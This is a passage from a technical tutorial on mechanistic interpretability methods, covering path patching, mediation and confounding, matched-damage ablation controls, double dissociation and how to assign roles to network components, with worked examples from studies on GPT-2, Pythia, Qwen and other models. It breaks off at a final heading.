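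G is a gate, which means it controls whether another component's path can carry an effect. Zeroing G blocks the effect of X completely, as zeroing M does, but patching G between the two runs changes nothing because its value doesn't depend on X. A gate whose value does depend on X is also a mediator, and its effect differs between noising and denoising. In the earlier example, the direct route acts as such a gate for M, since the term 3XM lets M add 3 more points when X = 1.

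These tests can still make a mediator M look like an unused copy if a duplicate can replace it, because noising M alone then changes nothing. Denoising M would reveal the error.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes a component's value for everything that uses it, so it cannot show which path the effect took. Suppose a component A copies the input and a later component B copies A. Two networks in which A's effect takes different paths then give the same total effect for A.

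- In a chain, the output is 3B, and the whole effect of A passes through B.
- With amplification, the output is A + 2B. A acts on the output directly, and B boosts it.

Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the output by 3 in both the chain and the amplification case. If B is held at 0, the same change has no effect in the chain and raises the output by 1 in the amplification case. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to make this distinction. It measures the effect of one component, the sender, along a chosen route to another, the receiver. Wang and colleagues carried it out in four runs.

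1. Run the original prompt and record the output of every attention head.
2. Run a changed prompt and record the same outputs.
3. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from the changed prompt, freeze all other heads at their original outputs, and record the input that now reaches the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with only the receiver's input overwritten by the recorded value. Everything after the receiver recomputes, and the change in the score is the effect of the route.

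Freezing the heads in step 3 prevents the sender's change from reaching the receiver through them. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs and the layer normalisation recompute, so their "direct" route from one head to another includes any paths through MLPs. Excluding those paths requires freezing the MLPs as well. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a head, or the residual stream at the end of the network. In the last case, the method gives the sender's direct effect on the logits.

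Researchers usually work backwards from the output. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes first patching each head's path to the logits, selecting the heads with the largest effects, and then patching the paths from earlier heads to the selected ones.

Pearl had already defined such path-specific effects in general terms. Each variable receives new values along the chosen connections and reference values along all others. Fixing a variable at a single value cannot do this, because in step 3 the receiver responds to the sender's new value while the other heads behave as if the sender had kept its old one.

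Joint ablation gives weaker evidence about routes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head. In every pair, removing one head reduced the effect of removing the other, with interactions from −0.004 to −0.503. A chain would produce this pattern, which agrees with the published IOI circuit. But two parallel components that work only together, like c and d, also give negative interactions, so establishing the order requires path patching.

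### Dependence can break along a chain

The output can depend on B, and B on A, without the output depending on A. Mueller shows this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so survival does not depend on the boulder.

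Joseph Halpern worked out when dependence does carry over from A through B to an outcome. Let A have two values, a₁ and a₂, which give B the values b₁ and b₂. The outcome must be c₁ whenever B = b₁ and c₂ when A = a₂ and B = b₂, and c₁ and c₂ must differ. The hiker example fails the last condition because the hiker survives both by ducking and when there is no boulder and no ducking.

Two other conditions are together enough, though not required: A can bring about every value of B, and B lies on every route from A to the outcome. Either condition can fail in a neural network.

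- Another route cancels the effect. Let B = A and let the output be 3B − 3A. Changing B alone by 1 moves the output by 3, and A fully controls B, but changing A never moves the output.
- A moves B too little. Let the output respond to B only below 4, and let A move B between 5 and 6. Setting B to 0 changes the output, but nothing A does will.

When A's routes to the output cancel, ablating A has zero effect on the output, even though A still mediates between the prompt and B and is part of an active route to the output. Path patching from A to B, with the direct route frozen, gives an effect of 3.

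Mueller expects that in trained networks, component A will often affect B, and B will affect C, without A affecting C. Many neurons influence B at once, so A alone seldom determines it, and the number of routes around B multiplies with every layer. The exception is a bottleneck such as the whole residual stream. Mueller therefore advises reading each connection in a circuit as a claim about only two neighbouring components, unless there is evidence that the effect carries further.

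### The succession feature in Pythia 70M

An earlier study by Marks and colleagues mapped a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a very small language model. After items 1, 2 and 3, for example, the model predicts "4". The circuit's components were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions that people can often describe. Marks and colleagues identified two mechanisms, one that copies elements of lists from earlier in the text and one that promotes the next item in a sequence.

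The succession mechanism began at a layer 3 feature with no inputs in the circuit. Something earlier in the network must have produced it, but the method kept only features with a large enough effect on the final answer.

Mueller repeated the search using the activation of the layer 3 feature as the score, instead of the difference between two answers' logits. This revealed a chain of earlier features. Some in the first layer detect particular numbers, some in the next detect sequences of numbers in any order, and some in the one after that detect increasing sequences. A parallel chain starts with features for commas and narrows to commas within lists of numbers. The result also suggested that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to numbers, although it had been treated as a general succession feature in the original circuit.

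The case shows that a search scored only on the final answer can miss the steps that build an important component. Mueller calls this single example an anecdote, and one person described the features by inspecting what activates them. The new search also returned features for numbers inside citations, probably because the test texts contained many citations. If a researcher kept every local dependency, the circuit would soon become too large to understand. Mueller suggests using more varied prompts, so that features that matter for only a few prompts would fall below the cut-off.

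### Confounding, and the choice of unit

In studies of people, mediation is hard to measure even when researchers assign the treatment at random. Robins and Greenland showed that a randomised crossover trial of the exposure cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. To measure the natural indirect effect of a drug through aspirin, researchers would need to know how an untreated patient would fare if they took as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment, but nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated at one time. Researchers also have to rule out confounders, such as an illness that leads people to take more aspirin and independently slows their recovery. Pearl's conditions for estimating the effects from data require, among other things, a set of measured variables that accounts for all such common causes.

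These difficulties mostly disappear inside a network because, as Vig and colleagues point out, a researcher can run the same sentence through the model under any intervention. Overwriting an activation also cuts it off from any causes it shares with other activations. The researcher can therefore compute the direct and indirect effects exactly for a given pair of prompts, and needs to estimate only when generalizing to other prompts.

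A harder problem is choosing what to treat as one mediator. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle. Suppose the pair is at (1, 0) on one prompt and at (0, 1) on another. Patching only the first neuron's activation from the second prompt into the run on the first prompt puts the pair at (0, 0), the centre of the circle. The pair mediates the difference between the prompts, but patching either neuron alone measures the network's response to a state it never reaches in normal use.

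The opposite mistake is to treat a mixture of signals as a single signal. If a neuron responds to both the sentiment and the topic of a text, patching it changes both signals, so the measured effect cannot be attributed to either one alone. Better prompts can help, but Joshi and colleagues note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate them.

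Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared several choices of unit in *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks and models up to Llama-3.1 8B. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons for locating the variables a task requires, such as the carried digit in addition. Distributed alignment search performed best. It trains on interventions to find directions that behave like a variable the researcher has specified in advance, so it can test a proposed mediator but can't discover a new one.

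## Matched-damage controls: telling a specific role from general harm

Most ablations harm a network to some extent, and large ones make it worse at nearly everything. When a behaviour weakens after an ablation, the removed component may have had a specific role in it, or the ablation may have harmed the network in general.

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the internal states of six language models to predict the brain activity of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They then zeroed a small "core" of parameters that mattered for all three languages, and the correlation between predicted and recorded activity fell by 60%.

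In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the same lesion raised perplexity on ordinary text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 150,000 for Qwen2.5, so the lesioned model did far worse than uniform guessing. A model this damaged would probably predict brain activity badly whatever the missing parameters had done. Cui and colleagues also tested random ablations, but a random ablation can rule out general damage as the explanation only if it harms the model about as much.

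### What a control can match

A control is an ablation of other components, chosen to resemble the ablation under test. Controls differ in what they hold equal.

| Held equal | Explanation it rules out | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| number of components | removing this many components always has the effect | layer, size of the disturbance, harm |
| number and layer | removing components at this depth always has the effect | size of the disturbance, harm |
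| size of the change in activations or logits | any change this large has the effect | direction of the change, harm |
| harm to the network | any network this badly damaged shows the effect | kind of harm |

Controls matched by number of components are the most common because they need only a random draw. Matching by harm takes more work because the experimenter has to measure the harm from each candidate control before deciding whether to keep it.

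### Equal number is not equal harm

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 24 layers. Six use ordinary attention, and the other 18 use linear attention, which takes less computation because it keeps a running summary of earlier tokens. To remove a layer, they passed its input on unchanged. They compared removing layers of each kind with removing the same number of layers chosen at random.

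| Layers removed | Perplexity (7.6 when intact) | Mean accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear-attention layers | 268,337 | 0.202 |
| 18 random layers | 1,748,920 | 0.199 |
| 6 attention layers | 625 | 0.210 |
| 6 random layers | 41,154 | 0.206 |

Removing 18 random layers raised perplexity 6.5 times as much as removing the 18 linear-attention layers, possibly because 18 random layers include, on average, 4.5 of the six attention layers, so removing them disrupts both mechanisms.

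The result for six layers depends on a single draw. One of the five random sets included layer 0, and removing that set gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, below the 625 from removing the attention layers. Averaged over all five draws, removing random layers therefore appears much more damaging than removing attention layers, although it was less damaging in four of the five. A random set of six has a one-in-four chance of including layer 0, so the mean of a handful of draws can easily fall above or below 625.

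### Heads from the same layer

Matching by layer would prevent this problem, because if a set had no components in layer 0, its controls wouldn't either. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used this kind of control on three language models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu selected heads by where they attend, mean-ablated them as a group, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating ten random sets of the same size in the same layers. The tasks included IOI and continuing "successor" sequences, such as a list of weekdays.

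| Model and task | Heads selected | Loss, selected heads (points) | Loss, random heads (mean ± standard deviation) | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, IOI | name movers | 18 | 0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
| Pythia, IOI | S-inhibition | 33 | 4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| OLMo, IOI | S-inhibition | 32 | 6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Pythia, successor | successor | 38 | 21.0 ± 29.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
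| OLMo, successor | successor | 81 | 57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Xu reports the ratio, which makes OLMoE's name movers look by far the most specific. But the ratio grows without limit as the average control loss approaches zero. Pythia's S-inhibition heads stand out slightly more when damage is measured in standard deviations of the control.

In OLMo, all five successor heads are in layer 0, and removing five other heads from that layer caused an average loss of 57.5 points. Xu explains that layer 0 processes the input in an essential way, so removing any five of its heads is destructive. The control shows that much of the loss is general, but its results vary too much to show how much is specific. Pythia's selected heads are in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, yet removing random sets of heads still had effects ranging from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1. A researcher who tested only one random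 set could have reached very different conclusions depending on which set was drawn.

Xu's IOI baseline calls for some caution because GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. The prompts or the set-up must differ in some important way.

### The size of the disturbance

Equal-sized sets of heads can also disturb a network by very different amounts when ablated. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of individual cells. Biologists hope to read its attention as a map of which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links, ablated the top-ranked heads, and measured the AUC for predicting which genes change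 when another gene is suppressed.

The intact model scored 0.704. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads didn't change the score significantly; it stayed between 0.701 and 0.704. Removing 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697. A weak intervention can't explain why removing the top heads had no effect on the score, because it changed the model's logits 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads did.

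Kendiukhov concludes that the relevant computation is spread across the network, but the position of the heads may be a simpler explanation. The intact score of 0.704 equals the score Kendiukhov obtained from the attention in layer 13 of 18. If the ablated runs also used layer 13, removing heads in later layers could not have affected the score. The attention that best matches known regulatory links is concentrated in late layers, which can strongly affect the logits but have little or no influence on layer 13. Random heads mostly come from earlier layers, which do influence it. This would also explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged. Comparing the selected heads with random heads from the same layers would test this explanation.

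The differences are small. The random heads lowered the score by 0.007. A gene's variance alone predicts the outcome with an AUC of 0.881, better than the model's attention does.

### The matched-damage procedure

A matched-damage control holds the overall harm equal and asks whether the target behaviour still suffers more.

1. Choose a measure of harm that is not the target score, such as the loss on ordinary text or the score on unrelated tasks. Choose it before looking at the results.
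2. Ablate the set under test and record the harm on one sample of data.
3. Draw many alternative sets, ablate each one and record its harm on the same sample.
4. Keep the sets whose harm falls within a tolerance fixed in advance.
5. On new data, measure the fall in the target score for the set under test and for every set kept.
6. Report the whole distribution of control results and where the tested set falls in it.

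Invented figures show how the conclusion can change.

| Set removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text | Fall in target score |
|---|---|---|
| set under test | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| random sets of equal number | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| random sets of equal harm | 0.30 | 1.8 |

The tested set appears five times as important as sets with the same number of components. But it lowers the target score by only 0.2 more than sets that do equal general harm, so nearly all of its effect is what one would expect in a network with that much general damage.

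Step 5 uses new data because measurements of harm are noisy. Some sets pass step 4 only because noise made their measured harm too high or too low, and on new data the measured harm will move back towards its true value. The experimenter should therefore measure harm again on the new data to check that the match still holds.

The number of controls limits the strength of the statistical claim. If k of B control sets do at least as well as the tested set, the usual estimate of the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). The lowest possible estimate is therefore 1/17, or about 0.06, with 16 controls and about 0.001 with 1,000.

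Sometimes no random set with the same number of components does as much harm as the ablation under test. The experimenter can then use larger control sets or weaken the ablation, for instance by removing only half of each component's signal. Larger control sets no longer match the tested set in size, while a weaker ablation tests a milder intervention than the original claim was about.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, used a partial version of this method. Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, and clinicians classify it by symptoms. Roll and colleagues zeroed part or all of a weight matrix in one layer of a small language model, had the model write text, and used another model to check it for 21 symptoms. They repeated this across five models.

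Damage to the MLPs produced slightly more symptoms than damage to attention, averaging 1.445 per response compared with 1.350. MLP damage led more often to vague or off-topic text, while attention damage disproportionately affected fluency and word forms. This difference in the mixture of symptoms remained when comparing lesions that produced similar numbers of symptoms or outputs of similar length. The total number of symptoms is the measure of general harm, and the mixture is the specific effect being tested.

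This is reasonable evidence that the two kinds of damage differ in more than severity, but the differences are small. The largest individual shift was 2.2 percentage points, towards text with unclear meaning. Roll and colleagues also acknowledge that their controls do not perfectly match the lesions' functional impact across all models and layers.

### When the claim is about other components

If a study claims that a component supports a behaviour, matching on damage to that behaviour would remove the difference the study needs to measure. But the target score can be one of the matched quantities when the claim is about which other components respond to a loss.

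Gong and colleagues needed such a control for conditional co-ablation, which finds backup heads by how much their effects grow once the name movers are removed. Any equally harmful ablation might increase the same heads' effects, so the researchers repeated the search after removing other sets of heads instead.

| Heads removed first | Damage to the logit difference | AUC for finding the backups |
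|---|---|---|
| name movers | 0.284 | 0.941 |
| random heads, matched on damage | 0.295 | 0.426 |
| other heads from the same layers | 0.085 | 0.536 |
| S-inhibition heads | 1.309 | 0.688 |
| induction heads | 1.336 | 0.359 |

For their strictest control, they drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the logit difference, size of the change in the model's output, and average depth. On two new sets of prompts, these 16 sets found the backups with an average AUC of 0.397 and 0.405, compared with 0.944 and 0.934 for the name movers.

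The gap is about four times the standard deviation among the 16 control sets, which is strong evidence that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. However, output displacement measures how far the probabilities move but not which tokens they favour, so a control set could match the name movers on this measure and still push the output towards quite different words.

Gong and colleagues also blocked one side effect of ablation, the change in how later layer normalisation rescales signals, by fixing the rescaling at its values in the intact model. This raised the AUC to 0.983. The backups kept 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. General rescaling therefore did not create the backups and had made them harder to detect.

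They also weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter. The damage from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, while the damage from ablating random heads fell slightly. General harm would not raise the damage for the backups alone. The even increases also favour a standing coupling over a recruited backup, although the figures are averages over prompts.

### An audit of a head-ablation study

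In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang checked each stage of an ordinary ablation study on GPT-2 small. The target task was copying. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. The unrelated task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20.

The audit first addressed an error in existing code, which zeroed each head only after the attention layer had mixed the heads' outputs. Huang moved the intervention to just before the mixing and compared the effects of zeroing each of the 144 heads under the two versions. The correlation was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. Controls cannot correct for this error because they would contain it too.

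Accuracy could also miss the damage an ablation does. GPT-2 small got 0% of the additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. It got 99.5% right on copying, and when accuracy is that high, an ablation can greatly reduce the model's confidence without changing its answer. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, which can rise or fall in both cases.

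Floors and ceilings affect other studies too. In Borobia and colleagues' experiment, mean accuracy was about 0.20 after every removal, which is roughly what guessing would score on four multiple-choice tests and one mathematics test where guessing earns nothing. Removing the targeted and random sets may therefore have produced similar accuracies because of a floor rather than equal harm. Xu found a ceiling effect. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads barely changed its accuracy on IOI but lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

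With the intervention and the score corrected, Huang selected the five heads whose ablation did the most damage on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating these heads one at a time lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. No control set had as large an average drop as the selected heads, so the p-value was 0.001 for both comparisons.

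This comparison confirms that the five heads' effects are repeatable, but it can't show that the heads have a special role in copying. Huang chose them because they had the largest effects, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical on the two halves of the data (a correlation of 0.974), so the top five were almost certain to beat random sets.

For that, Huang subtracted each head's damage on addition from its damage on copying.

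| Test | Selected heads, copying minus addition | p-value against random heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 200 examples per task | 0.139 | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 examples per task | 0.056 | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2, 200 examples per task | 0.492 | 0.001 |

Huang had committed to running the larger test once and reporting the result whatever it was, and the claim of specificity failed it. The first run shows why, because the heads also did substantial damage on addition. If the average damage on copying was 0.412 and the difference was 0.139, the damage on addition was 0.273, about two thirds as much. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where many ablations do general harm.

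The claim held in DistilGPT2, a smaller model in the GPT-2 family with different heads, where the damage on addition was only 0.094. That is one positive result, and addition is an odd comparison because neither model can do it. A change in the probability of the right sum probably reflects how well the model handles numbers and question formats, so it measures general harm more than arithmetic.

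Huang's control sets match the tested heads in number and layer, but not in the damage caused by ablating them. An experimenter could match damage using the same data by keeping only the random sets that cause about 0.273 damage on addition, then comparing their damage on copying. Huang also estimated each control set's effect from single-head ablations, so these figures could not be used to detect heads that substitute for one another.

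### Double dissociation

Researchers can also rule out general harm without matching it, if two ablations produce a double dissociation. This means that removing set A harms task 1 more than removing set B does, while removing B harms task 2 more than removing A does. Neuropsychologists have long looked for this pattern in patients with brain damage.

A double dissociation, in which ablation A harms task 1 more than ablation B does but B harms task 2 more than A does, cannot be explained by a single scale of general harm. Suppose a single number h measured all the harm an ablation did, and both tasks got worse as h increased. Then h would have to be larger for A to explain the result on task 1 and larger for B to explain the result on task 2, which is impossible.

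A single dissociation is weaker evidence of a specific role than a double dissociation. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered performance on IOI by 82 points but did not lower it on a task about later years. The heads may be specific to IOI, or IOI may be easier to disrupt. Removing a different set of five heads lowered performance on the years task by 69 points. If removing those five had little effect on IOI, the double dissociation would be complete.

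Cui and colleagues found that zeroing the parameters that mattered most for English, Chinese or French mainly weakened the prediction of brain activity in native speakers of that language, and the models still worked. These language-specific lesions are much better evidence of specific roles than the core lesion, which damaged everything.

Even so, a double dissociation does not show that each set serves only one task. Suppose task 1 has a score of 2x + y, task 2 has a score of x + 2y, and each task succeeds when its score is at least 2.

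| Removed | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 3 |
| x | 1 | 2 |
| y | 2 | 1 |

Removing x makes only task 1 fail, and removing y makes only task 2 fail, although both components contribute to both tasks. According to Roll and colleagues, Plaut and Shallice's 1993 simulations similarly produced crossed deficits from graded damage to a network without separate modules.

### Where matching falls short

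Two ablations can match on one measure of harm and differ widely on another. In Borobia and colleagues' experiment, removing 18 linear-attention layers and removing 18 random layers gave almost the same accuracy, so a researcher who matched on accuracy would have accepted the random layers as a control. But their perplexities differed by a factor of 6.5. Using several measures reduces this risk, but fewer sets match on all of them. Gong and colleagues matched on three measures and kept 16 of 5,000 sets.

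A good match may not exist. If ablating one layer does far more damage than ablating any other, as with layer 0 in the hybrid model, no other single layer can serve as its control. The experimenter can then only compare it with larger sets of layers or study it under a weaker ablation.

Matching can also remove part of a real effect. Induction heads help a model copy repeated phrases, which are common in ordinary text. A researcher who studies copying and matches controls by their loss on ordinary text will therefore count some of the heads' contribution to copying as general harm. Loss on text without repetition would be a fairer measure of general harm.

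Finally, a control set may share the role under test. In the five-component network, ablating c or d alone does 2 points of damage, so d is the closest match for c. The two components produce those 2 points together, but their equal damage might suggest that c does nothing special. Something similar may explain why the backups could still be found, with an AUC of 0.688, by removing the S-inhibition heads, since those heads direct the name movers' attention. Joint ablation can reveal such a control, as the interaction of −2 between c and d shows here.

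## Assigning a role from several tests together

An experimenter who runs only one kind of test can easily misjudge a component's role. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* points out, for example, that when components are redundant, ablation alone makes each one look dispensable, while patching alone can push the output further than expected.

### What each result supports

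The table lists possible results of tests on a component i, some of which also involve another component j. "Yes" means the result establishes the role in the background tested, "no" means it rules the role out there, and "?" means it does neither.

| Result | Contributory | Conditionally necessary | Conditionally sufficient | Redundant | Mediating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating i alone lowers the score, but the behaviour survives | yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
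| Ablating i alone changes nothing | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| The behaviour survives the loss of j but fails when i goes too | yes | yes | yes | ? | ? |
| Inserting i brings about the behaviour | yes | ? | yes | ? | ? |
| Joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages, and neither ablation alone raises the score | yes | ? | ? | yes, with j | ? |
| Joint damage is no larger than the sum | ? | ? | ? | no, with j | ? |
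| Patching i from a matched prompt along one path changes the score | yes | ? | ? | ? | yes |
| Patching i along that path changes nothing, in either direction | ? | ? | ? | ? | no, on that path |
| Other ablations that do equal general harm lower the score as much | yes, perhaps only through general harm | ? | ? | ? | ? |

If ablating a single component has no effect, the component could still have any of the five roles, because the result rules out only necessity in the intact network. The entries for joint ablation assume a signed score that is not near a floor or ceiling. Even then, "no" applies only to the pair tested, because a third component that substitutes for them can hide their interaction.

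### The five components

The next table shows the results of these tests on the five-component network, whose intact score is 6 and whose threshold is 4. Component b gives the same results as a, and d gives the same results as c, with the letters exchanged.

| Test | a | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation alone | no change | score falls by 2, behaviour survives | score falls by 1, behaviour survives |
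| Ablation after another removal | behaviour fails once b is gone | behaviour fails once e is gone | behaviour fails once c is gone |
| Insertion | enough if e is present | enough if a and d are present | enough if a is present |
| Joint ablation | interaction of +3 with b | interaction of −2 with d | interaction of 0 with every other component |
| **Roles established** | contributory, conditionally necessary, conditionally sufficient, redundant with b | contributory, conditionally necessary, conditionally sufficient | contributory, conditionally necessary, conditionally sufficient |
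| **Still indistinguishable** | duplicate or backup | partner of d, or link in a chain with d | specific contributor or general support |
| **Test that would decide** | removing one of the pair while freezing the other | path patching between c and d | matched-damage control |

All five components are contributory, conditionally necessary and conditionally sufficient, so they can be distinguished by their interactions but not by these three roles.

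Resolving the remaining ambiguities requires tests beyond the scores above. Either a or b could be the backup, so the experimenter has to run the freezing test in both directions. Path patching between c and d has an effect in one direction if one passes on the other's signal, and in neither direction if a later component multiplies their outputs. A matched-damage control for e would require a second score, because the formula describes only one behaviour.

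A component's role can also differ between prompts, for instance when b is inactive on some of them. A researcher can classify each prompt separately to avoid averaging over different roles, as Huang and Wang did with questions about national flags.

### A network with known roles

Nobody knows the true roles of a trained network's components in advance, so the test results can't be checked against them. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built a network of 24 components whose true roles are known.

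| Components | Kind | What removal does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | critical | a large loss from removing one |
| 3 pairs | redundant | little loss from removing either, a large loss from removing both |
| 3 pairs | complementary | removing either member disables the pair |
| 2 pairs | replaceable | a loss from removing the active member, which its standby can repair if put in its place |
| 3 | peripheral | a small loss |
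| 2 | neutral | no loss |

In a replaceable pair, unlike a redundant one, the standby does not take over by itself. Ablation alone would make the standby look neutral, so finding it requires a substitution.

A learning program that did not know the roles then experimented on the network. It measured harm as the mean squared change in the output probability, divided by the variance of the intact network's output. It removed each component alone, removed only 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and tried eight substitutions. The rule for choosing pairs gave 40% of the weight to similar connections, 25% to correlated activations, 20% to the harm from removing each component alone, and 15% to chance. Tomaszewski withheld at least one redundant, one complementary and one replaceable pair from these experiments, so that the program had to predict their results.

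In each of 20 networks, the program ranked the three critical components above all others. Ranking by weight size or by single ablation did equally well, so this task was easy. The table gives the average precision for the other roles. Average precision is 1 if a ranking places all the true pairs at the top.

| Role | Program | Adding up single removals |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable | 0.746 | 0.064 |
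| Redundant | 0.541 | 0.011 |
| Complementary | 0.016 | 0.011 |

The baseline in the last column is weak. It assumes that harms add up, so it predicts no interaction for any pair and cannot rank the pairs. Its score of 0.011 is the share of true pairs, 3 out of 276. The program's results for redundant and replaceable pairs are therefore far better than chance, but the comparison does not show that they beat a stronger method.

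The program predicted the right sign of the interaction for 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but for only 18% of complementary pairs. Tomaszewski does not know why, and lists the measure of harm, the choice of experiments and the learner's capacity among the possible reasons. The joint-ablation test was probably not at fault. Tomaszewski had checked beforehand that every network satisfied the inequalities that define the roles, so removing all 276 pairs should have identified the complementary ones. Testing every pair is easy with 24 components but takes far more runs in a large network.

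Two further results are reasons not to rely on a clever choice of pairs. On the withheld redundant and complementary pairs, the program's average error was 0.028, compared with 0.021 for a version trained only on single removals, so the evidence from pairs did not help where it should have mattered most. In a second experiment with 30 new networks, increasing the number of randomly chosen pairs from 4 to 56 reduced the prediction error from 0.034 to 0.015, but choosing pairs by the weighted rule was no more efficient than choosing them at random.

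### Causal relevance and causal role

Even a full set of ablations may not show what a component computes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role, in the paper's sense, is the operation it performs. Calling a component "redundant" or "conditionally necessary" describes its relevance precisely but does not identify that operation.

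Their main example comes from zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence a song region in the bird's brain, singing is disrupted at once. When they permanently destroy the region, the song suffers at first but later recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so its immediate effect is not due only to the loss of what the region itself does. An experimenter who had seen only the silencing would have overestimated how much the bird depends on the region.

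Ablating a component in a network with fixed weights resembles the sudden silencing, because later components receive input they are not adapted to and the network can't recover over the following days as the bird does. The closest equivalent of the permanent lesion would be to ablate the component and then continue training the network. Some compensation does occur within a single run, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of self-repair varies with the input.

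One recommended approach is to state the proposed operation first, then derive predictions that a rival account would not share. For example, if an S-inhibition head turns the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, ablating it should change where the name movers attend but should not change the earlier heads that detect the repetition. A fall in the logit difference alone would fit many other accounts.

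Identifying how components relate to each other also takes several tests. In mice, neurons on both sides of a motor area stay active while the animal waits to make a planned movement. Each side might work alone, the two might be redundant, or they might depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and help to restore the other. Silencing only one side at a time could not have established this.

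### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used four tests to examine how far several kinds of evidence together support a claim about an attention head's operation. The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with prompts on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

1. **Ablation.** Zero the head and check whether one kind of prompt suffers more than the others.
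2. **Decoding.** Check whether a simple classifier can read the requested operation from the head's output.
3. **Repair.** After the ablation, restore the head's original output in the same prompt, either only where the model reads the question or only where it produces the answer.
4. **Transfer.** Copy the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a matched prompt that asks for another, and check whether the model switches operation.

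Quirke calls the property behind the first test necessity, although damage shows only that a head contributes. The fourth test is the most demanding, and its result means little without controls. For instance, if a patch from 6 + 3 makes the answer 9 more likely, it may have carried either the instruction to add or the number 9. A same-answer control uses a patch from a prompt such as 3 × 3, which has the same answer but requires a different operation. If both patches have the same effect, there is no evidence that the first patch transferred the operation. A same-computation control keeps the operation and changes the wording or the numbers.

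In questions about clock times, patching L0H0, a head in Qwen, seems to transfer general information about the source prompt. Quirke repaired 82% of the damage from ablating the head by restoring its output in the question, but only 6% by restoring it in the answer. Patching the head from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. These results made L0H0 look like a good candidate for carrying the operation, but the same-computation control raised the log-probability by 1.338, and the patch also made irrelevant answers more likely.

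In another Qwen head, L14H15, a few directions in the output carry information about comparisons such as "largest" and "smallest". Strengthening this signal raised the log-probability of the other prompt's answer by 0.222, but same-answer controls could move the scores by a similar amount. In a test on ten closely balanced prompts, the model never changed its answer.

Heads selected together can also have different roles. Among the five heads that mattered most to Llama's digit questions, two supported the answer, one was needed while the model read the question, and one had a mixed role. Patching all five at once would combine these effects.

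None of the heads tested passed all four tests. This is good evidence that the first three do not imply the fourth, but weaker evidence that no head carries a reusable operation. Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the head-transfer results lack complete confidence intervals. The positive control, a task direction already known to work, raised Qwen's success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unspecified, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. A transfer can therefore fail because the prompt's instruction overrides it.

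### Wording a role claim

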